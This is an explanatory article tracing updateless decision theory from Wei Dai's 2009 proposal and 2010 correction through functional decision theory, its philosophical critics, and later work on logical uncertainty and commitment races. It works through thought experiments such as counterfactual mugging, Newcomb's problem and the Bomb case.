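# Updateless decision theory: Wei Dai's 2009 proposal and what became of it

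## What did Wei Dai propose in 2009, and what did he correct in 2010?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it observed anything, even when its observations imply that another action would now be better. Wei Dai proposed it in August 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and revised it in February 2010. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later developed functional decision theory, which is closely related. In 2023 Dai wrote that he was unsure whether UDT was on the right track.

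### Two theories and two puzzles

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. Most decision theorists start from expected utility. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. For each available act, it multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome if it acts that way, and adds up the products. It then picks the act with the highest total. The words "if it acts that way" are a problem because philosophers read them in two ways.

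Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act that causes the best expected results, given what you now know. The probability of an outcome may depend on the act only to the extent that the act helps bring the outcome about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts this with dependence that is "merely evidential". Under evidential decision theory (EDT), which also counts that weaker dependence, you choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had chosen, given what you now know.

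CDT and EDT agree in most everyday choices but disagree in Newcomb's problem. William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* gives the usual figures. Omega, a very reliable predictor, has set two boxes before you. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Omega put $1,000,000 in Box B, which is opaque, if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

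A CDT agent takes both boxes because their contents are already fixed, and together they always hold $1,000 more than Box B alone. An EDT agent takes only Box B because it treats its choice as evidence of what the boxes hold. If Omega is right 99 times in 100, the expected payoff is $990,000 given that the agent takes only Box B and $11,000 given that it takes both.

EDT agents therefore already collect the million, so Newcomb's problem alone gives no reason to look for a third theory. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which CDT and EDT agents make the same choice, and it seems to be the wrong one. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands on one side, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands on the other, Omega works out whether you would have paid and gives you $10,000 if you would have. You first hear of this after the toss, when Omega explains the rules and truthfully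 tells you that the coin landed on the side where you are asked for $100.

Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. An agent who updates revises its probabilities based on what it has seen. Once it learns how the coin fell, it gives the losing side probability 1 and no longer counts the $10,000. Paying then costs $100 and refusing is free, so CDT and EDT agents both refuse, although both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough.

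LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent given the chance to commit early strictly prefers a different choice from the one it will make in the moment. For a CDT agent, that chance must come before Omega examines it. Once Omega has a copy of the agent to simulate, a CDT agent refuses even if the coin's result is still hidden, because nothing it does can now affect the copy.

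You could close the gap by agreeing with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you ever failed to pay Omega, since paying would then cost you less than refusing. Nesov ruled this out by having the toss happen before you know about the game, so that whether you pay depends only on how you make decisions. Commenters on his post disagreed about whether paying could be rational. One pointed out that handing over $100 now doesn't raise the chance of getting $10,000, since the coin has landed and the offer won't be repeated. Another replied that heads and tails were equally likely, so you should want to be the sort of person who pays, and that sort of person pays when asked.

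### The 2009 theory

Dai is a computer engineer who wrote the Crypto++ cryptographic library and proposed b-money, an early scheme for electronic currency. He wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had not published his own "timeless decision theory" for such problems and seemed unlikely to do so soon.

The post describes the version that Dai later called UDT1. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to an input, X, a string of bits holding all its memories and sense data. It must return an output string, Y. It cannot choose Y by running S, because the question is what S ought to be.

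Dai then asked what follows if S returns Y on input X instead of some other string Z. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y and run differently from then on. The choice of Y can also affect a program that contains no copy of S, because the program may contain a different routine that always returns the same output as S, or the first bit of that output. Dai called these effects the logical consequences of a choice, and they take the place of causal consequences in CDT. Predictors need no special treatment, because if Omega's method of prediction tracks what S returns, the choice of output for S has consequences for the prediction, no matter when Omega made it.

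To get from programs to the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent does not know which program the universe is, so it works with a list of programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. An execution history E1 is a full record of one way P1 might run, E2 is a history of P2, and so on. A utility function U assigns a number to every combination of histories E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩. In the simple case, where what the agent wants from one program does not depend on what happens in another, U splits into a utility function and a probability for each program. Those probabilities are the agent's prior, which it holds before it observes anything. They are part of the agent's design, and no later input changes them.

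The remaining part is what Dai called a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how the programs would run for each output the agent might give. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote it as a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs have the histories E if the algorithm returns Y on receiving X. For each possible output the agent computes

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

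summing over every combination of histories E, and it returns the Y with the highest result.

In this formula, the input X only identifies the question the agent is answering ("what if I return Y when I receive X?"). The agent does not use it to rule out worlds in which X never turns up. On LessWrong, UDT1 is compared with EDT, in which an agent computes expected utility conditional on both its action and its observations. A UDT1 agent does not condition on its observations.

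In Newcomb's problem, the new theory gives the same answer as EDT. Dai explained in a reply to a reader that S would detect that the world program calls it twice, once inside Omega's simulation and once for real. The output "one-box" applies to both calls, so Omega fills the box and S then collects the million.

For counterfactual mugging Dai wrote a short program. The agent's balance starts at $100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and takes $100 away if S answers "give $100". On tails, it runs Omega's prediction of what S returns on the input "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The agent values money in proportion to its amount and weights the two runs equally. With a perfect predictor the final balances are these:

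| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that has just received the input "heads" still averages over both columns, so it pays. On average, paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing, the same difference Nesov calculated for the moment before the toss. Even if Omega's predictions are imperfect, the agent should pay as long as doing so raises the chance that Omega predicts "give $100" by more than one percentage point. Paying costs $100 in the heads run, and each percentage point adds $100 to the expected payoff in the tails run.

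The answer depends on what else the agent thought it might meet. Caspian, a user who had read *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagined a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Nesov replied that the commitment is to pay in exactly the situation he described, not to pay anyone who asks. That is a fair reply if rewards for refusing are much less likely than rewards for paying, but how likely they are depends on the prior, and UDT1 contains no rule for choosing one.

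Dai's second example was meant to show that an agent can learn without updating. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, a rule under which honest probabilities do best on average. The program calls S with the list of colours drawn so far.

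Suppose the first ball was red, so the input is "red". A Bayesian reasoner would discard every order of drawing that begins with white and answer 4/9, because four of the nine remaining balls are red. The UDT1 agent keeps all the orders in its sum. But in the orders that begin with white, the program never calls S with the input "red", so the agent's answer to that input doesn't affect the score. In the orders that begin with red, the next ball is red in four cases out of nine, so the answer that maximises the average score is also 4/9.

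So the agent behaves as if it had updated whenever its answer cannot affect the worlds its observation rules out. This is true of the urn but not of counterfactual mugging, because Omega's prediction in the tails run depends on what S returns on "heads".

Yudkowsky replied in the comments to *Towards a New Decision Theory* that he had been saving his own theory for a possible PhD thesis. He congratulated Dai on reaching its key insight, that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a computation and take into account whatever follows from that output. He added that his own theory could not handle counterfactual mugging, and he soon began calling Dai's theory "updateless". Dai credited Nesov with the idea of not updating and claimed only to have restated it more clearly.

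The idea had earlier versions. In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher argued for giving up the sure $1,000 in a variant of Newcomb's problem even when the large box is empty. Dai, who came to the subject through puzzles about anthropic reasoning (reasoning from the fact of one's own existence), sent a mailing list an email in 2006 that he later called a "proto-UDT", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*.

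### The 2010 correction

Dai had also mentioned a cruder method for the urn, which was to generate many random functions from histories to predictions and keep the one with the best average score. This method searches over policies, which are complete mappings from every possible observation to an action. His formula instead picks a single output for the input the agent has received. Dai had assumed that an agent choosing each output well would end up with the best policy anyway, but in February 2010 he published a counterexample.

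Omega copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Copy 1 must work out what its own choice implies about copy 2's. If it supposes that copy 2 will choose the same, A and B are both worth nothing. If it supposes that copy 2 will choose the opposite, A and B are both worth $10, so it may as well take A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so both get nothing.

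UDT1 can get this case right if the agent starts with the mathematical intuition that A is the winning answer to the input "1" and B is the winning answer to the input "2". The copies will then choose differently. But this means the intuition contains the solution before the agent begins to reason, and UDT1 doesn't explain how it got there.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a case that makes the fault easier to measure. Someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second time, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

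Suppose the agent treats its two choices as independent, and let q be its probability that its other instance presses red. Pressing red is then worth $5 × q and pressing green is worth $10 × (1 − q), so the agent presses red whenever q is above 2/3. If q is 0.7, red is worth $3.50 and green $3.00. An agent that starts with this belief will press red both times, which confirms the belief, and collect half of what it would have received by pressing green both times.

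The fault arises only if the agent knows which turn it is. As Demski and colleagues note, if the two turns looked identical, the agent would press green every time. Both turns would give it the same input, so one output would determine both presses, and the only possible results would be $10 and $5.

In Dai's correction, UDT1.1, the agent chooses a policy before it considers its input. It uses its prior to work out how well every possible policy would do and picks the best. It then looks up what that policy prescribes for the input it has received. The button problem has four policies. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and each of the two mixed policies earns nothing, so the agent presses green both times. What it expects of its other instance no longer matters, because it is choosing for both. In the copying case, two policies tie for best, but copies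 that run the same code will break the tie in the same way and choose the same policy, so one takes A and the other B.

In McAllister's notation, with f for a policy, the two versions compare as follows:

| | UDT1 (2009) | UDT1.1 (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Options compared | outputs Y for the input X | policies f, covering all inputs |
| Expected utility | EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E) | EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E) |
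| Output | the best Y | f(X), for the best f |

X does not appear in the UDT1.1 sum, so the agent could do the calculation once, before any input arrives, and consult the result afterward.

### What the correction costs, and what stayed open

That single calculation is enormous. If an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions and sees one of two possible observations after each choice, then over three steps it may have to act in any of seven situations: one before any observation, two after the first and four after the second. A policy fixes an action for each situation, so there are 2 to the power 7, or 128, policies. Over ten steps there are 1,023 situations and 2 to the power 1,023 policies, a number with 308 digits.

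A UDT1 agent compares only two actions in whichever situation it has reached, which leads to the coordination failures just described. Demski and colleagues think it is infeasible to build a powerful agent that makes all its choices in one big computation, because a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation. They therefore find UDT1 more promising to work with than UDT1.1.

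Dai called the correction straightforward when all the agents have the same source code and preferences. But when agents differ, there is no single policy for all of them to pick, and he suspected that reasoning about the logical links between their decisions would not always lead them to a good and fair result. Such reasoning had already failed to coordinate even two copies of one agent.

Dai's original 2009 post named two larger problems. One is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not worked out, such as a distant digit of pi. The proposal assigns this problem to a subroutine called the mathematical intuition, and Dai could describe what the subroutine should produce but not how to build it. He was not sure that maximising expected utility is the right response to uncertainty about mathematics, and he used the rule as a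 placeholder. When Yudkowsky credited him with a decision algorithm that an agent would not want to replace, Dai answered that he had not found one yet, because the proposal had "huge gaps that need to be filled". Later researchers put most of their effort into logical uncertainty.

The other is how to translate preferences. People care about things like their health and their friends, while the agent in UDT needs a utility function over the execution histories of programs. Someone has to state which histories are better in a way that matches what people meant, and Dai had no method for doing it. He wanted a very general solution. In his third example, the agent has preferences over all mathematical structures, in line with the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai proposed this as the default setting for any decision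 theory, arguing that nobody can rule the hypothesis out.

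## What did functional decision theory add, and what did philosophers object to?

Yudkowsky published his own theory as *Timeless Decision Theory* in 2010. In one argument, he compares Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion, in which a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also tends to give them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A CDT agent takes both boxes, and it smokes because smoking doesn't cause the cancer. An EDT agent, on the usual reading, takes only Box B, but it doesn't smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently take one box and smoke.

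Yudkowsky imagined offering a CDT agent two binding commitments in advance, one to take only Box B and one not to smoke. The agent would accept the first because it makes the predictor more likely to fill Box B, but reject the second because it wouldn't prevent cancer. So Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ in a way that matters even to a CDT agent, and a better theory could treat them differently.

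In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein added a case in which EDT agents lose money. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She then sends you a letter asking for $1,000, but only if the house is clean and you will pay, or if it has termites and you will not.

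Once the letter arrives, paying would prove that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But your willingness to pay affects when the letter comes, not whether there are termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, someone who would pay loses an average of $100,000 to termites and another $900 to the predictor. Someone who would refuse loses only the $100,000.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares proposed one rule for all these cases. A functional decision theory (FDT) agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best results. Two calculators both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum, even though neither affects the other. A good prediction of your choice likewise depends on your decision function, but a lesion does not. An FDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem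 and smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

### The formula

The agent has probabilities P, a graph G and an observation x, and it chooses

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome, E means expected value, and "argmax" picks the act a for which that expected value is highest. The graph has nodes for physical events and for the outputs of mathematical functions, and arrows showing what depends on what. The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one node to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest alone. A CDT agent applies it to its physical act, while an FDT agent applies it to the output of its decision function. The predictor's prediction is downstream of that output, so it is recalculated too.

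Yudkowsky and Soares apply the formula to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in Box B if she predicted you would take only that box after seeing that it was full. You see that it is full. CDT and EDT agents compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes.

An FDT agent instead sets the node for its output on seeing a full box. Suppose it would take both boxes if it saw that Box B was empty. If its output for a full box is "one box", it gets $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,000 with probability 0.01, an average of $990,010. If the output is "two boxes", it gets $1,001,000 with probability 0.01 and $1,000 with probability 0.99, an average of $11,000. So when it sees that Box B is full, it takes only that box and leaves the other $1,000.

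This is close to what a UDT1.1 agent would do, but the two theories differ in how the agent works out the results of a choice. An FDT agent needs a graph of dependencies and intervenes on one node in it. A UDT1.1 agent has no graph and relies instead on Dai's "mathematical intuition", which is most naturally read as conditioning on the agent's own output.

Like UDT1, the FDT formula selects an act for the observation x, while UDT1.1 selects a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes that they prefer a version that selects policies. They left that version out for simplicity because, as far as they could tell, the difference matters only when several agents must coordinate, as Dai's two numbered copies had to.

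Like a UDT1.1 agent, an FDT agent doesn't update its probabilities when it observes something. The observation determines which node in its graph it sets, whereas a UDT1.1 agent uses the observation to look up an entry in its policy. The two agents would make the same choices if the FDT agent chose policies instead of acts and its graph matched UDT1.1's mathematical intuition.

### Supposing something impossible

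A deterministic function that returns "one box" for a given input does so by mathematical necessity. To evaluate the alternative, the agent must suppose that the function returned "two boxes", which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 not equalling 7336. Such suppositions are called logical counterfactuals. Pearl had shown how to work out a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for the wider graph that FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares called this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

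They were hopeful because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But the comparison helps less than it seems to, because the mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is false, whereas an agent that has worked out its own choice knows the alternative is impossible.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal that rejected it, published his objections on his blog in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. Schwarz points out that, by that standard, if FDT's output were "two boxes" then Box B would be empty and would also hold a million dollars. If the agent instead stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, its beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability. It is also unclear what else to hold fixed,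 such as whether FDT would still give the same answers to other problems if it gave a different answer to this one.

Schwarz asked why the supposition has to be mathematical. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which might have been true, since some possible agents do choose A. This works well when the predictor has studied the agent, because a different kind of agent would have led her to a different prediction. It is less clear that it works for a twin in another room, whose choice doesn't result from what kind of agent the first one is. Schwarz offered the idea as a question and did not develop it into a theory.

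The graph is also hard to draw when the predictor does not simulate anyone. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. This predictor isn't running your decision function, so an FDT agent would apparently take both boxes, though Newcomb's problem was supposed to show the merits of taking one. Several commenters answered that taking both is correct here, since an English person who takes one box is still English and still finds Box B empty. That is a good answer, but it means FDT gives no verdict on a problem until someone says how the predictor works.

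MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical object computes. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. It computes the same function as ours if the sign means "positive" in that country, but a different one if it means "negative". One commenter replied that the two calculators match under a simple translation, which is all the agent needs. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, agreed that the problem was serious, and wrote that a satisfactory account must not imply that the same computation is running in all sorts of unrelated objects.

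No account of logical counterfactuals has won general acceptance since. In his comments on MacAskill's draft, Demski reported that researchers could use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, to define something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities. This approach matched FDT in some problems but not in general. Dai's 2023 list of UDT's unsolved problems ended with how to define logical counterfactuals and whether the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions.

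### Whether doing well makes an act rational

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that its agents end up with more of what they want. Schwarz replied that this depends on which people you compare. Suppose you can pay a blackmailer $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in this position again. Among people who have received the demand, those who pay do far better, but people who would refuse are less likely to receive it.

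An FDT agent does not always refuse to pay a blackmailer. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1 and exposure would cost $1,000,000. He targets everyone who would pay, and mistakenly targets someone who would refuse with probability e. Refusing then costs e × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1, so an FDT agent refuses only if e is below one in a million. A commenter made this point in general terms in 2022. Schwarz replied that a fallible blackmailer can still target an FDT agent by mistake, and the agent then accepts ruin to save a dollar.

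Schwarz agrees that it can make sense to consider how often an agent meets a problem, at least when this results from its own dispositions. But then how well an agent does depends on its environment, which might include someone who punishes FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by claiming success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz notes that a supporter of CDT could call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. He would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others and has a vengeful streak, which would also cooperate with its twin and deter blackmailers.

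His Procreation case is meant to show FDT agents doing worse than CDT agents. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable, though you would rather live miserably than never have existed. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", you would probably not exist. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in the same position has none and lives well.

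One commenter objected that the comparison is uneven, because the FDT agent chooses between misery and never having existed, while the CDT agent chooses between misery and a good life. Another argued that the father can't have faced the same choice, since his existence did not depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that you only need reason to believe that the father faced it, and asked for a proper application of FDT instead of informal remarks.

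An FDT supporter can still say that having children is the better policy for anyone who wants to exist. But you already exist, so this is the blackmail dispute again, about whether to weigh a danger that you know did not come about. Procreation differs in that the earlier choice was your father's. In Schwarz's alternative, you suppose only that you are a different kind of agent, so your father's choice stays the same and you have no reason to have children.

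### The Bomb case

MacAskill constructed a case with much higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict you again.

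Suppose you would accept a loss of $10 billion to avoid burning to death. Your expected losses are then:

| | Take Left | Take Right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $10 billion × 10⁻²⁴ = $10⁻¹⁴ | $100 |
| After you see the bomb | $10 billion | $100 |

An FDT agent uses the first row and takes Left, while CDT and EDT agents use the second and take Right. The FDT agent would take Right only if it valued avoiding the fire at more than $100 ÷ 10⁻²⁴, or $10²⁶.

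MacAskill argues that taking Left breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you know for certain what each act will bring, choose the one that brings the most. Commenters pointed out that this principle also forbids paying in Parfit's hitchhiker. In that case, a driver rescues you from the desert only if she predicts that you will give her $1,000 once you reach the city. When you get there, you know you are safe, so the principle requires you to keep the money. But a driver who expects this leaves you to die. Anyone who thinks it is rational to pay her must therefore reject or restrict Guaranteed Payoffs.

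Demski compared the person facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and then complained after losing. He thought the right standard was expected utility under the prior that defines the problem. MacAskill found it striking that the FDT paper never states this standard. He also thought it gave silly results. If you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since learned that you prefer hummus, your prior still favours avocado. Demski replied that the prior ranks policies, and the best policy is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer. This answers the sandwich objection, but it doesn't show why someone looking at a bomb should care how well a policy does on average.

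Another commenter noticed that the story also leaves out what the simulated version of you saw. If the simulation saw no bomb in Left, your response to seeing one had no effect on the prediction, and an FDT or UDT agent can safely take Right. MacAskill's objection applies only if the simulation saw the bomb too.

### Commitment and measured success

MacAskill suggests using CDT to judge people's characters and rules as well as their acts. Defecting against your twin can then be the right act, even though you should be the sort of person who cooperates. FDT supporters want the act and the disposition to match. Philosophers were still rejecting FDT in June 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published a "comprehensive case" against it in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*.

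In July 2026 Elias Schmied proposed treating theories like FDT as accounts of commitment. Everyone agrees that committing yourself before a blackmailer studies you can help. You could make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who has done this takes Left in the Bomb case to keep that commitment, and we can explain the choice this way without calling it rational.

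This makes the behaviour easier to understand and separates commitment from the problem of logical counterfactuals, but it offers no guidance to someone who never made the commitment. A commitment also can't influence a predictor who has already finished studying you, whereas an FDT agent acts as if it had always been committed. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has yet predicted them in enough detail.

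Claiming that one theory outperforms another requires a measure of performance. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) uses the average utility a population would have if a policymaker could make everyone follow a given theory, for example through education. He compares EDT, CDT and a new "personal decision theory". As he defines them, a CDT agent picks the act with the best average effect across the population, while a personal decision theorist picks the act with the best expected effect for that particular person.

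He proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other under two conditions, and that CDT does at least as well as EDT. The agents must have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and their theory must affect their utility only through the act they choose. Newcomb's problem can break the second condition, because the predictor may respond to the agent's theory before the agent acts.

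For that problem, Sjölander assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, and that she treats theories alike if they lead to the same choice. CDT then does better than EDT only if

Δ < x/z

where x is the small sum, z is the large one, and Δ is how much likelier the predictor is to predict "two boxes" when people follow CDT instead of EDT. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, x/z is 0.001, so EDT does better if the choice of theory shifts the prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. FDT appears only in a footnote, but under the same assumptions every theory that always takes one box does exactly as well as EDT. The result therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares if the question is which theory to teach people before they meet the predictor. Schwarz and MacAskill are asking what a person should do once the prediction has been made, and a population average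 does not settle that.

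## Can an agent be updateless about mathematics it has not yet worked out?

Omega could run counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi instead of a coin. If the trillionth digit is odd, it asks you for $100. If the digit is even, it gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid had it been odd. You haven't worked out the digit, and Omega didn't choose it for its parity (perhaps you named the position before hearing about the game). You therefore give odd and even a probability of 1/2 each, and the expected value of being someone who pays is again $4,950.

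If an agent computes the digit, finds that it is odd, and acts on its latest beliefs, it gives the even case probability zero and refuses to pay. Unlike a coin toss, the digit of pi could not have come out differently, so to keep its reason for paying, the agent has to go on weighing a case it has proved impossible. It could avoid this by never computing the digit, but an agent that avoids arithmetic will do badly at most other tasks.

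### Probabilities for unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start, so it cannot represent an agent that is unsure about a digit of pi. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, works like a betting market. Simple programs called traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements, and the price of a share serves as the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

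If late digits of pi are hard to predict, a logical inductor eventually gives "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. It also learns patterns among statements long before it can prove the statements, and it comes to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones.

These guarantees only cover the long run. As Demski and colleagues note, a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has not had time to make them coherent. A UDT agent that used them as its prior would make permanent commitments based on nearly arbitrary probabilities. The agent could let the inductor run for a year and then freeze its beliefs, but by then the inductor might have worked out the digit Omega asks about.

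Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, distinguishes plannable observations, for which you could write down a response in advance, from unplanned ones, for which you couldn't or didn't. The result of a coin flip is plannable, but what you will believe after a long calculation is usually unplanned, and UDT doesn't specify how to respond to it.

### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on a version of UDT that used logical induction, argued in February 2024 that an agent has to trade the benefits of learning against those of being updateless. Learning helps it act well in its actual situation, while not updating lets it cooperate with the versions of itself that would have existed if things had turned out differently. He thought Omega's offers were rare, but that bargaining between agents often has the same structure.

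His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each driver loses 10 points in a crash, 1 point for swerving while the other goes straight, and nothing for going straight while the other swerves. You could watch the other driver and go straight only if they swerve. But if they know this is your plan, they will go straight and you will have to swerve. If you had committed to going straight whatever happened, they might have swerved.

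Giving way loses you 1 point. Committing loses you 10 points if the other driver goes straight anyway, so it is the better choice if you think the probability of that is below 10%. If both drivers think so, both will commit and each will lose 10 points. This is a commitment race, in which each agent gains by committing before it learns about the others. Even thinking about what the other driver will probably do can give you a reason to back down, so you have an incentive to commit before you have thought much.

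Soto explained why an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If the way it decides depends on what it has learned, other agents can exploit that dependence as before. Otherwise, it has chosen in advance to ignore the information. An agent could avoid this dilemma if it knew exactly where each fact would matter. For example, if only a quiz host would ever ask about the digit of pi, the agent could commit to computing it for the quiz and forgetting it afterwards. But agents rarely know what situations they will face.

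Yudkowsky replied in the comments that being updateless had never meant refusing to learn. An updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so information can't harm it. This is right about the digit of pi, since an agent can plan to compute the digit, use it in the quiz and still pay Omega. Soto agreed, and said that he had caricatured updateless agents as afraid of information. But he argued that the agent's prior must settle which actions will depend on which facts before the agent has learned much. Agents with different priors will settle this differently and may still crash.

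Another commenter suggested that an agent should update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent pays when Omega tosses a coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit of pi, and it never has a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter was willing to lose the second kind of game because it seemed rare. Soto doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between calculation and observation. He also expected that some agents would still try to gain an advantage by committing before thinking.

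A third proposal was to punish drivers who commit to going straight. If the two drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, each would lose half a point on average. If the other driver refuses the coin and always goes straight, you can make them lose more than that on average by going straight more than 5% of the time yourself. Soto asked why you would still risk a crash once you knew that the other driver had committed. The other driver might also have a different idea of what is fair, and punish you for acting on yours.

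### Changing the prior

Others have tried to let an updateless agent correct a bad prior. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (July 2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin considered agents that have failed to think of some possibilities. In their version of Chicken, Alice plays against someone who predicts her policy and moves first. She assumes he will swerve if he predicts she will go straight, so she plans always to go straight. Then he goes straight, and it occurs to her that he might be a "crazy" type who goes straight whatever she plans.

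A closed-minded agent would keep to the original plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had if it had thought of crazy predictors, and switches to the plan that is best by that prior. With the same payoffs as before, an open-minded Alice swerves if that prior gives crazy predictors a probability above 10%. Unlike an ordinary agent, she doesn't raise this probability after seeing her opponent go straight.

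A normal predictor can exploit this by going straight to make Alice think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and loses a point that a closed-minded agent would have kept. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always follow the best plan according to its revised prior and always avoid this kind of exploitation. They favor following the best plan. They did not try to address logical uncertainty.

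In August 2024 Demski defended a broader kind of open-mindedness, in which the agent also comes to accept some of what it observes. He imagined Omega returning every week to ask for another $100, always based on the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have given you $10,000 for each week you would have paid. Under UDT, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first, so the agent keeps paying forever. Demski expected many people to feel foolish after paying for so long, especially if Omega had used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

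One commenter would pay every time for a coin toss but leaned towards never paying for a digit of pi, and another saw nothing wrong with UDT's answer. Demski conceded that the example persuaded only people who already shared his doubts, and he thought another of his examples was stronger. Suppose your prior includes a world of lizards who reward you if your policy is to refuse to pay Omega on Earth. Even if that world has a probability of one in a million, a reward of more than about $5 billion outweighs the $4,950 you expect to gain from paying. A UDT agent still counts that reward after seeing that it is on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world it is in, and a broad prior will contain many such worlds.

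One commenter objected that an ordinary Bayesian agent could likewise avoid apples all its life because it believed a god would reward it after death. Demski answered that UDT has this problem too, and that the lizards are harder to deal with. Another commenter pointed out that worlds that reward refusing might cancel out worlds that punish it. Demski admitted he had overstated his case, but he didn't expect everything to cancel.

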